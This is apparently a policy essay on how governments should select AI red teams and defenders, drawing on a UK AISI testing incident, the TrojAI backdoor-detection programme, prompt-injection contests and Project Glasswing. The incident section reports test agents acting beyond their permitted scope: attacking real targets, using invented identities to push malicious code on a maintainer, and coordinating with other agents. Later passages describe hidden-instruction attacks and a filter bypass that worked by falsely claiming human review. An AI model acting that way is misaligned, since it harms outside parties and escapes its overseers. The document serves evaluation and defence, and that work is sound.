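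An organisation's capacity to test depends on its people, computing power and access to the model. The ECB warns that small teams can fall short during holidays or when staff leave, and requires replacements to be available. A bank's red team gets at least 12 weeks for its active attack, but testers of new AI models told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that they sometimes had days instead of weeks. Researchers often share one rate-limited connection to the model with other testers. If a tester's share came to 200 requests an hour, a single benchmark of 4,400 prompts would take 22 hours.

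A government should therefore ask who controls the resources a candidate plans to use. Adan and colleagues distinguish authority over the design of a test from authority over the computing power, data, funding and model access it requires. In the 12 African evaluation projects they examined, teams that had authority over the design but not the resources never had more than partial independence. A candidate that relies on a developer's free credits may write excellent tests but be unable to repeat them the next year. The government can sometimes fix this by supplying the computing power and negotiating access.

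The ECB's test for a conflict of interest is whether interests arising from current or earlier services could unduly influence the provider's judgement. Past work does not automatically exclude a provider, but the bank and the provider must both show that the conflict has ended. For AI auditors, Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. Disclosure is hard to verify, so the contract should let the government cancel if the provider has left something out.

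### Why certificates predict skill poorly

The ECB's guidance tells buyers how to examine testers' certificates but doesn't recommend particular ones, because certificates come and go and differ between markets. Some exams are entirely multiple choice, while others require candidates to carry out attacks in a laboratory. Some are unsupervised, so a colleague could help, and the questions and answers to some are easy to find online. A certificate may be valid for life, and its requirements may have changed since the tester earned it. The ECB concludes that banks should not rely on certificates alone and should question testers about their knowledge and experience.

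Even a demanding exam tests one person on tasks the examiner already knows how to solve, whereas a government is hiring a team to find flaws nobody knows about. In AI, a technique that worked on last year's models may also fail on this year's.

Years of experience and client references have similar weaknesses. A tester may have spent five years running the same automated scanner, and a team's references may all come from clients who never learned what it had missed. Certificates and references still help to exclude people with no relevant background, and they are easy to check. A sensible buyer would use them to draw up a shortlist and then watch the shortlisted teams work.

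### A trial with planted flaws

In such a trial, the buyer prepares several copies of a system, puts known flaws into some and leaves the others unchanged. The benefits office might give one copy of its assistant a permission error that exposes other people's files, and train another to misbehave when it receives a particular phrase. Each finalist gets the same access and the same amount of time, and none is told how many flaws there are.

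A government office can estimate a team's detection rate by planting flaws and measuring the share the team finds. The estimate is accurate only if the planted flaws are as hard to find as natural ones. Suppose a team finds 10 of 20 planted flaws but would find only 10% of natural ones. If it then reports 2 natural flaws in an AI assistant, the office will expect about 2 more, when there may be 18.

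Small trials are also imprecise. If all the flaws are equally difficult and the team's chances of finding each are independent, finding 10 of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate of about 30% to 70%, at 95% confidence. With 40 of 80 found, the range narrows to about 39% to 61%. A trial with 20 flaws can screen out a very weak team but can't reliably rank two good ones.

The untouched copies show how often a team reports flaws that don't exist. Suppose one finalist finds 10 planted flaws and files 2 false reports, while another finds 14 and files 30 false ones. If each report takes four hours to check, the office spends 4.8 hours per real flaw on the first finalist's reports and about 12.6 on the second's. But the office should try to reproduce a report before calling it false, because a copy with no planted flaws may still have natural ones, and a team that finds one deserves credit.

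Most serious candidates will now bring their own AI agents, which makes it harder to separate a candidate's skill from its agent's in a trial. Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult cyber range, or simulated network, that UK AISI had built. A mediocre firm with a subscription to such a model might do very well in a trial. To see what each candidate adds, the buyer can run a widely available agent on the same systems beforehand. If the agent alone finds 12 of the 20 flaws, a candidate that finds the same 12 and 2 others has added 2.

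Candidates could also learn to pass the trial without becoming better testers, much as a student might memorise old exam papers. They might do so in several ways:

- A firm that has taken part before may recognise the kinds of flaw the organiser likes to plant.
- If the original model is public, a team with access to the internal numbers can compare the two versions and see where the organiser changed something. A real test offers no such shortcut.
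- If the score counts findings, a team may collect many easy flaws and ignore a difficult, dangerous one.
- A firm may send its best people to the trial and junior staff to the job.

Having different people plant new flaws for each round would solve much of the first problem. The organiser can counter the second by also making harmless changes to the clean copies, so that a difference no longer indicates a flaw. Weighting the score by severity helps with the third. The contract can address the last by naming the people who took part in the trial and requiring the government's consent to replace them, as the ECB's guidance does for changes to a bank's red team.

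The planted flaws also have to stay secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements for outside evaluation protect evaluators' privacy particularly badly, though evaluators may need that privacy to keep their test sets intact. A trial carries the same risk, because a candidate whose agent runs on a commercial model may send every flaw to that model's developer, which might later supply the system under test. The buyer should either provide a model on its own computers or assume it can use each flaw only once.

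### The UK AISI incident

A trial of this kind measures how well a team attacks. It would not have revealed the weakness exposed at UK AISI in July 2026, when AI agents in one of its tests attacked people and organisations outside the test.

AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes what happened when the institute compared an existing cyber range with a new one. It ran seven models on the ranges, 122 times in all, and gave an agent a hacking challenge each time. To see what the models could do at their best, it had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and allowed the agents onto the open internet, where they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real targets. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining models took none.

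In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents used the accounts and materials it had left. This also made the test results less reliable, because an agent that uses another's work has not solved the challenge alone.

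AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but in several cases only the vigilance of individuals had prevented it. The activity began on 25 July, and nobody had set up live monitoring of the test itself. On 28 July the institute's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

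AISI gave several causes. The agents pursued their goal persistently, and nobody had told them to use the open internet only for the task or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. This only partly explains the behaviour, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI could not yet say how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

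AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. It had first tightened control of internet access, started monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed the design of its tests and test environments, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency. In August it had promised to check that each task is correctly specified and can be solved by the intended route.

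### Containment as a qualification

The incident shows that a qualified tester must also be able to keep its own AI agents within the agreed limits. The banking rules apply the same idea to human attackers by banning attacks on systems outside the scope and requiring switches that end an attack at its agreed limits. A buyer can rely partly on training, contracts and fear of prosecution to restrain human testers, but none of these restrains an agent. In a follow-up on 23 October, AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

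Australian government guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), is a starting point for checks on testing organisations. It tells them to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools and network access, use short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke, and rehearse emergency shutdowns. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

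A buyer can test much of this directly. It could set up a dummy website outside the agreed scope, have the candidate run a harmless agent instructed to contact the site, and measure how long the candidate's staff take to notice and stop the run. Ideally, the network blocks the attempt. AISI's July arrangements would have scored well on stopping the agents but badly on noticing them. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, as warning that detection after an incident would not be enough.

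The buyer should also check whether the candidate's insurance covers harm that an AI agent causes without being told to, since a policy written for human misconduct and negligence may not. The final report should record what network access the agents had, because tighter controls can make a test less realistic. For example, an agent that fails without internet access might succeed with it.

Government testers need the same scrutiny but are less likely to get it, because no buyer inspects them before they start. AISI had skilled staff, trusted access to the models and years of practice, but it still kept a rule on internet access that had suited earlier, weaker models. A good safety record with older models is therefore limited evidence that an organisation can test newer ones safely. AISI planned an independent review of the incident by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Other governments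 could arrange such a review before anything goes wrong, and repeat it whenever their testers gain access to a much more capable model.

Moving the testing to industry would not remove the risk. Axios reported in July that OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing. A government also needs a qualified backup tester, because AISI's highest-risk cyber tests stopped for about two months while companies kept releasing models.

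## What each kind of organisation brings, and how to combine them

A backup tester is most useful if it works differently from the first, because teams with similar training and tools tend to miss the same flaws. Governments can choose among AI laboratories, defence contractors, specialist AI security firms, government research centres and national laboratories, university groups, non-profits, and crowds recruited through contests. Few of these can run a whole test alone, and the best-documented government projects combined several.

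### TrojAI: a contest to find hidden backdoors

In 2020 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started a programme called TrojAI. It paid research teams to write detectors, software that could tell AI models containing a trojan from clean ones. A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model, for instance by tampering with its training data. The model works normally until a particular trigger appears in its input.

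The teams inspected models and did not attack working systems, so they were not a red team in the full sense. But they had to find flaws that somebody had deliberately hidden, as in a trial with planted flaws, and IARPA kept score for years. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, list four performer teams:

| Lead organisation | Type | University partners |
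|---|---|---|
| Peraton | Defence contractor | Purdue, Massachusetts, Indiana |
| ARM | Chip designer | UC San Diego, Maryland (Baltimore County) |
| SRI International | Non-profit research institute | Boston, Stony Brook |
| ICSI | Non-profit research institute | None listed |

Four other bodies ran the tests: NIST, the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and Sandia, a national nuclear weapons laboratory.

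Each of the first four rounds used about 1,000 models that recognised traffic signs, half of them with backdoors. The performers received some models to practise on and then submitted their detectors as sealed software packages. The testers ran the packages on models the performers had never seen and published the scores. They also kept a "holdout" set and gave the performers no feedback on it during the round, so nobody could tune a detector to it.

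### What the contractor, the universities and the non-profits added

Peraton's team had the strongest record. Working with Purdue and Rutgers, it submitted the best single detector on the holdout models in six of the first nine rounds. These entries were under the name of Perspecta, a contractor that Peraton later took over. However, the team's authors on the final report include only one from Peraton and ten from its partner universities. Author lists are a poor measure of effort, but a government that hires a contractor for its AI skills should ask who will do the work.

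A contractor is more likely to have cleared staff and premises, knowledge of military equipment and people who can manage a government contract. This helps explain why established companies lead all the known SABER awards. Its usual weakness is that it may also build the kind of system it is supposed to attack. Contractors are also too expensive for small tests. Lockheed Martin's SABER contract costs about $214,000 per person per year, based on HigherGov's staffing estimate. At that rate, a ministry with $100,000 would get less than six months of one person's time.

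University groups seem to have supplied most of TrojAI's researchers, since 26 of the 33 performer authors give a university affiliation. The Purdue and Massachusetts groups worked on trigger inversion, which works backwards from a model to the trigger that sets it off. Reese and colleagues call this arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds. The usual weakness of university research is that it fits the problem at hand too closely. The performers tuned their detectors heavily to each round, and moving a technique from images to language took them significant work. A buyer should therefore budget for adapting a university's tool.

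ICSI, a non-profit with just two authors on the final report, produced the best single detector on the holdout models in the eighth round, which used models that answer questions about a text. Small non-profits can also serve as independent reviewers, as METR was to do after the UK AISI incident. But a small staff can't cover every subject or take on several urgent tests at once. Non-profits that test commercial models usually need the developer to cooperate in giving them access. Those without cleared premises cannot take on secret work as a prime contractor.

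### Research centres and national laboratories as examiners

In TrojAI, the government's research centres and laboratories built and marked the test. They suit this role because they have long-term funding, can keep test material secret and have less to gain commercially from the result. NIST still works this way. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July that the agency would grade models on exclusive data.

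The Software Engineering Institute showed why examiners need research skills too. In one round with language models, the top four detectors perfectly separated clean models from those with backdoors, scoring 1.0 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The institute then tested the detectors on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably. Some detectors' scores fell much further than others did, and the worst fell to roughly the level of guessing. A government that had bought the winning detector because of its leaderboard score could have missed a weak backdoor, which might still be good enough for an attacker with many chances to use it. A similar check on question-answering models lowered the typical score by less than 0.05, so the problem is not universal.

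National laboratories also employ people whom a government cannot easily find elsewhere. Judging whether a model's advice on nuclear weapons is correct requires both expertise and a security clearance. But there are few such laboratories, and their experts are also needed for other government work.

Conflict-of-interest rules often keep these bodies out of competitions, as in SABER, and an organisation that plants the flaws can't also be paid to find them. A government should decide early which of its centres will act as examiners and which, if any, will act as attackers.

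### Why secret work is hard for universities

TrojAI suited universities because most of it was open. IARPA released datasets, anyone could submit a detector to the public leaderboard, and the performers published many papers. SABER is much more closed. DARPA requires approval before publication and set two boundaries within the programme, one for classified information and one for controlled unclassified information, which the government restricts even though it is not secret.

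Such limits affect a university more than a company. A doctoral student needs publishable results to earn a degree and find a job. If the agency takes six months to review a paper, a rival group may publish first, and if the agency classifies the result, the student may have nothing to publish. Excluding foreign students from part of a project also prevents the research group from discussing all its work together, and the person who knows a method best may not be allowed to see how it performs.

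The government has good reasons for the limits, though. A paper that explains how to stop a particular military drone would help an enemy do it. TrojAI largely avoided this conflict because the testers had made the sabotaged models for the programme, so a paper about them did not expose the weaknesses of a system in service.

A government can use the same approach elsewhere by paying a university to develop attack methods openly on artificial targets, then having cleared staff try them on the real system. The inventors may never learn why their method failed, and the cleared staff may use it badly, so at least one member of the university group should ideally hold a clearance. Another solution is to run a separate research centre for government work, with its own staff and rules, as Johns Hopkins and Carnegie Mellon each do. If a university has no such centre, the contract should set a deadline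 for the agency to review papers and list the kinds of detail it may remove. A group that learns these terms only after winning the contract may have to withdraw.

### AI laboratories and specialist firms

The companies that develop the leading models know the most about how those models fail, and they control access to them. In spring 2025, UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped sponsor a public contest to attack AI agents. The contest included unreleased models, which outside testers could not have obtained without the developers' help.

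Developers also have an interest in the result. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up contest with scenarios that UK AISI and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped to design. Of the paper's 31 authors, 17 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, and 5 for the British and American government institutes. The organisers gave the models random false names so that participants could not easily favour or target a particular company, but this did not protect the choice of scenarios from bias. A government that uses developers' staff should have someone else approve the test design.

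Commercial rivalry keeps AI developers out of many tests. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, are unlikely to let each other's staff study the internals of an unreleased model. Governments can therefore use developers more easily as advisers, or as defenders of their own models, than as attackers of another company's.

Gray Swan, the specialist firm that ran both contests, contributed a website for attacking the models, a community of attackers and experience in judging their entries. It also makes Shade, an automated attack tool that has been used in evaluations of leading models. Specialists like this can start quickly because they attack AI systems all the time. But their experience is often narrow, and a firm that knows chatbots and agents may know little about radio links or drone cameras. A young firm may also lack the cleared premises that military work requires. Many specialists depend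 on AI developers for income or investment, or work for both developers and governments, as Scale AI does under its agreement with CAISSI.

### What crowds can do

A contest invites anyone to take part, instead of relying on a chosen team. In both of Gray Swan's contests, participants tried to make AI agents break their rules, for example by disclosing a patient's records or making a forbidden purchase. The first, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), let participants either type to the agent directly or hide instructions in material it would read, such as an email or a web page. The second allowed only hidden instructions, and in most scenarios the agent's final reply also had to conceal what had happened.

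| | First contest (March–April 2025) | Follow-up contest |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| AI models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Prize money per successful attack | About $2.80 | About $4.60 |

In the first contest, participants got every model to commit every type of violation. Hidden instructions succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, and direct chat in 5.7%. An office whose assistant reads letters from the public therefore has a strong reason to test for attacks through letters as well as through chat. In the follow-up, success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

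The prize money per successful attack is small compared with a contractor's fee, but it excludes the cost of the platform, the models and the judging. There are also fewer flaws to fix than successful attacks, because many attacks exploit the same weakness. Many were variations on one trick, and in the follow-up, Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

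Successes in the follow-up rose almost in proportion to attempts until the contest closed, so the crowd would probably have found more working attacks in a longer contest.

Judging so many entries requires an organised process. In the first contest, AI systems made the initial decisions, and UK AISI's experts could review appeals. UK AISI and the US institute now called CAISI coordinated the process, so both governments had a useful role without having to recruit attackers.

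Skill also varies widely within a crowd. A small number of the follow-up's 464 participants had a disproportionate effect on its results, so the headcount overstates how many capable testers took part. OpenAI's o3 may have looked weaker than it was in the first contest because it joined late, after participants had practised on other models. In the follow-up, the organisers turned off extended reasoning in most of the models so that models without it could compete fairly. They also showed attackers the earlier conversation and the exact action to trigger, which real attackers would seldom know. The success rates are therefore better for comparing models under the same conditions than for predicting how often attacks will succeed in real use.

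Singh and colleagues, who observed three public red-teaming events and interviewed 26 people, raise a different objection, that the public can only test systems companies have already built and has no say during development. They also see such events as public education. A government that wants citizens to influence a benefits assistant should consult them before it buys one, and should not treat a red-teaming event as a substitute.

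Secrecy is the main barrier to using a crowd. A government cannot give hundreds of strangers access to real case files or a classified drone. The benefits office could give them a copy of its assistant with records of invented people, but they would not find flaws that arise only from the real files and connections.

Opening a contest to everyone does not guarantee many entrants, either. Anyone could enter TrojAI's leaderboard, yet IARPA engaged less of the research community than it had hoped. Prizes and regular events probably attract more people. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan had held its hidden-instruction contest six times by August 2026, with UK AISI and CAISSI as partners, and followed it with a three-week public bounty for attacks on the agent software that companies use. A recurring contest also keeps attackers in practice, so a government does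 not have to start recruiting when a new model arrives.

### Choose a set of teams, not the top scorers

Suppose a government runs a trial with ten planted flaws, numbered 1 to 10, and can afford two of the three finalists. Team A finds flaws 1 to 6, team B finds 1 to 5, and team C finds 7 to 9. Ranked singly, A comes first with six, B second with five and C last with three. The combined results look different:

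| Teams hired | Flaws found | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1–6 | 6 |
| B and C | 1–5 and 7–9 | 8 |
| A and C | 1–9 | 9 |
| A, B and C | 1–9 | 9 |

A and B, the two highest scorers, together find six flaws, the same number A finds alone. Adding C, the lowest scorer, raises the total to nine. Even B and C together find more than A and B. The buyer should therefore ask how many flaws each candidate would add to those the others find.

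With a longer shortlist, the buyer can check every combination in a spreadsheet, since ten candidates form only 120 possible groups of three. The buyer can also give serious flaws more weight and subtract the cost of each team. However, C might have found its three extra flaws partly by luck, so a second trial with new flaws would be worthwhile before the buyer signs an expensive contract.

Agreement between similar teams can also make a system look safer than it is. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. A buyer can similarly estimate the total number of flaws by multiplying the numbers that two red teams found and dividing by the number they both found. For A and B this gives 6 × 5 / 5 = 6, which is the number they have already found between them, but four more flaws remain.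 The estimate is too low because the method assumes that the flaws one team finds are no more likely than others to be found by the second team, and A and B are good at the same things. The method can't produce an estimate for A and C because they found no flaws in common.

No team in the example finds flaw 10, and real teams also share blind spots. In a public contest in 2024, the Software Engineering Institute entered a tool that turns a model's hidden trigger into a picture. A hundred people tried to recognise each trigger from a list of eight options. On average, 59% recognised a trigger that was a small patch on an image, but only 12.5% recognised one that changed the style of the whole image, the same as guessing. Most other entrants also did badly on style triggers, so hiring several of them would still have left many of these triggers unidentified. Some of the money would have been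 better spent on developing a new method.

### What happened when TrojAI pooled its teams

TrojAI's testers checked whether a mixture of detectors from different teams would beat the best team's detectors. For two rounds, they used the detectors' outputs to train random forests, programs that combine the predictions of many decision trees. They built one forest for each team's detectors and others for mixtures, then scored them all on the holdout models. Lower scores are better, and a detector that always gave a probability of 50% would score 0.69.

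| Detectors used | Image round | Text round |
|---|---|---|
| Best single team | 0.233 | 0.280 |
| Other single teams | 0.295 and 0.380 | 0.329 |
| Small mixed set | 0.149 (5 detectors) | 0.218 (4 detectors) |
| All eligible detectors | 0.148 (17 detectors) | 0.203 (7 detectors) |

In the image round, a detector that always gave the right answer a probability of about 86% would score 0.149. The best single team's score of 0.233 corresponds to about 79%. Five well-chosen detectors did practically as well as all 17, and one of the five came from the team that scored worst on its own.

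Pooling did not always work, however. Over nine rounds, the testers also tried two other ways of combining verdicts. In five rounds, at least one of these methods beat the best single detector on the holdout models. In the other four, including the text round in the table, the best single detector beat both methods. In that text round, the random forest used the same seven detectors and beat the best single one.

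Reese and colleagues suspect that the failed combinations were fitted too closely to the data used to build them, and that similar errors across detectors added to the problem. Similarity cannot be the whole explanation, because pooling worked in the seventh round and failed in the eighth, even though the seventh round's detectors agreed with one another more.

Human red teams' findings are easier to combine than TrojAI's detector outputs in one respect. TrojAI had to reach a single verdict on each model, so a bad detector could make the combined result wrong even when a good one was right. A buyer of red teaming can keep every flaw it manages to reproduce, even if weaker teams missed it. But the buyer also receives every team's false reports and has to pay someone to check them.

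### What variety costs

Teams report their results in different ways, which makes the results harder to combine. In TrojAI's image round, some detectors output only 0.1 or 0.9, while others output a different probability for each of the 288 models. The testers' first method for choosing a varied set of detectors picked too few of the simpler ones, and they had to correct it by hand. Red teams cause the same problem when one rates a flaw "critical" and another rates it "medium". A buyer can make the results easier to combine by setting one report form and one severity scale before the test, and by naming a person to merge duplicates.

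Every additional team brings more people who know the system's weaknesses. If each team had a 2% chance of leaking something, independently of the others, hiring four would raise the chance of at least one leak to about 8%. To reduce this risk, the buyer can give each team only the information it needs. After the follow-up contest, Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on openly available ones, and gave the full data to UK AISI and CAISSI. It publicly released 95 attacks on Qwen, an openly available model, that had not worked on any closed model.

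More teams do not guarantee better results, even with an unlimited budget. When TrojAI's testers repeated the text-round comparison 1,000 times on random parts of the data, the forest with all seven detectors was better on average than the one with four, but its worst score was 0.499, compared with 0.327 for the smaller set (lower is better). An office that must avoid a very bad result may reasonably prefer a few teams it has examined closely.

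With a fixed budget, an extra team also leaves less time for the others. Six weeks of paid testing could go to one team or be split evenly between two. The second team is worth hiring if it arrives with finished tools and finds different flaws. If it would mostly repeat the first team's work, the office should give the first team all six weeks.

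## Choosing the defenders

Hiring more attackers is pointless if nobody repairs what they find, so a government also has to consider who will defend. The term "blue team" covers three roles, and each poses a different selection problem:

- **The owner** supplies the system and repairs it. A government usually gets this defender along with the product.
- **A paid defence builder** develops protections for other people's systems. A government can choose one by competition, but it needs a way to tell a strong defence from one that only looks strong.
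- **An early-access defender** gets a powerful AI model before the public does, so that it can find and fix flaws in its own software. Someone has to decide who goes first.

### Owners, and why nobody could replace them

In 2025 the American and British government institutes attacked OpenAI's and Anthropic's products while the companies defended them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how CAISI, since renamed CAISSI, tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI found two software flaws that looked useless to an attacker at first because of other protections. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed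 the flaws within one business day.

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the release of GPT-5 in August. The testing produced more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded by changing its products, how it enforced its rules and how it trained its filters. UK AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, building an attack that worked across many harmful requests took sophisticated techniques, and the attempts set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have caught a real attacker.

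Both institutes also attacked successive versions of Anthropic's filters, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Testers could get past an early version by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the material, and Anthropic patched that weakness. Another attack disguised entire harmful exchanges. In response, Anthropic restructured its safeguards, which also protects against related attacks.

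No outside party could have taken the companies' place. The testers needed unreleased prototypes, models without safeguards and live scores from the filters, which only the owner could supply. Repairs depended on the owner even more, since a contractor could have advised OpenAI on what to change in ChatGPT Agent but could not have altered the code and delivered the new version to every user. Openly downloadable models are a partial exception, because a government can hire someone else to retrain its own copy or put filters around it.

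The published evidence comes mostly from the companies. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's research with concrete security improvements but refers readers to the companies' posts for the details. *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), confirms that the institute received in-depth access. The one-day repair concerned a single serious attack, and OpenAI gave no repair times for UK AISI's reports. A buyer should ask for the full repair record, including the flaws that took longest to fix.

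A government therefore chooses this kind of defender when it chooses the product, much as DARPA got SABER's blue teams from existing projects without a competition. The benefits office could still compare suppliers before it buys an assistant by reporting the same kind of flaw to each finalist, timing the repair and then trying close variants of the attack. A supplier that takes a week but blocks the variants has done more than one that blocks only the exact attack within a day. The contract should guarantee access for testers and set repair deadlines, because a developer that cooperates voluntarily can later withhold a model.

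### Paid defence builders: the GARD programme

DARPA started GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) in 2019 to develop defences that many owners of AI systems could use. DARPA (2019) explained that existing defences protected only against specific attacks their designers had defined in advance. It gave the example of an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's AI mistook for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A defence designed for one such alteration may fail against a different one.

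DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*, sought theory, defence algorithms and evaluation methods. It allowed grants and cooperative agreements as well as contracts, which made it easier for universities to take part. Intel and Georgia Tech led a team working on defences, and Intel was the prime contractor for four years, according to I-Connect007's *Intel Joins GA Tech in Darpa Program to Mitigate Machine Learning Attacks* (2020).

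Other groups built the means of testing. DARPA's *GARD* names researchers from the contractor Two Six Technologies, IBM, the non-profit MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research. They produced:

- Armory, a testbed that runs repeatable attack scenarios against different defences
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defences that existed before GARD and that the programme extended
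- APRICOT, a dataset for testing printed patches that mislead object-detection systems in real scenes
- a set of "test dummies", each representing a common approach to building a defence.

This separation matters because people who build a defence tend to test it against the attacks they designed it to stop. A good result then shows that the defence works as intended, but a real attacker will study it and look for what the builders overlooked. The builders also have little incentive to spend months breaking a method they hope to publish or sell. MeriTalk reported that GARD's manager, Bruce Draper, pointed to cryptography, where the technology improves because outsiders get to "take a run at things". The *ASTRA* team's second round showed that a better attacker can change the conclusion about whether a defence works.

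A shared testbed lets a government compare defences under the same conditions, but builders will learn to do well on any fixed set of attacks. The government therefore also needs outsiders who know how each defence works and can invent attacks against it.

It should also measure how much a defence interferes with ordinary work. Imagine that the benefits office receives 10,000 letters a day, 10 of which contain a hidden instruction for its assistant, and that two builders offer filters:

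| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks stopped | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Share of honest letters stopped by mistake | 2% | 0.2% |
| Honest letters stopped each day | About 200 | About 20 |
| Share of stopped letters that are attacks | About 4% | About 29% |

Filter A catches one more attack a day but leaves staff about 180 more honest letters to check. If one successful attack could expose thousands of files, the extra work may be worthwhile. If tired staff would start releasing letters without reading them, filter B may protect the office better. Filter A would win a competition that scored only the share of attacks stopped.

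### Early-access defenders: Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model could find and exploit software flaws. Instead, it would let selected organisations use the model to secure their software, as Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes. These defenders used the model to attack their own code and then repaired the flaws it found, rather than protecting the model itself.

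Anthropic chose the participants. The 11 outside launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and healthcare. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic chose them because a successful attack on each organisation's code could be catastrophic, and it estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

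By 22 May, the defenders, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners, had already found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older model in an earlier version.

Repairs came much more slowly. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain:

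| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

The maintainers had repaired about 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic thought its count missed some repairs, but several maintainers said they were severely short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average. At that pace, a volunteer who received 20 at once and repaired them one at a time would finish about six within the usual 90 days before public disclosure. A government choosing early-access defenders should therefore check how fast a candidate can repair flaws, and perhaps pay for more maintainers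 before paying for more scanning.

In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The company launched a programme for power grids, water systems and transport, working through firms that already protect such systems, such as Accenture, Booz Allen Hamilton and Dragos. Sabin (2026) noted in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* that it was unclear who would pay for the computing and how the firms would install repairs without disrupting a utility's service. Some of these firms may also want red-team work, and a government would have to decide whether one firm can hold both roles.

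### What governments did

Washington's influence over the list grew during the spring. In April the National Security Agency was using Mythos Preview, and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre was reportedly testing it. But Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA, the civilian agency that helps protect banks and power plants from cyberattack, had no access. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff. It got access in June, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026), but the White House had still not given the agency clear rules for using the model.

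When Anthropic proposed adding about 70 companies in the spring, the White House objected. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributes the objection to concern about misuse and a fear that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the companies without degrading the government's own use. The worry about misuse had some basis, since a small group of unauthorised users had gained access on launch day.

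In June the Commerce Department went further and imposed export controls on a successor model, Mythos 5. Two weeks later it exempted organisations on a list attached to its letter, Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. For a short time the government was in effect choosing the defenders. It then lifted all the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

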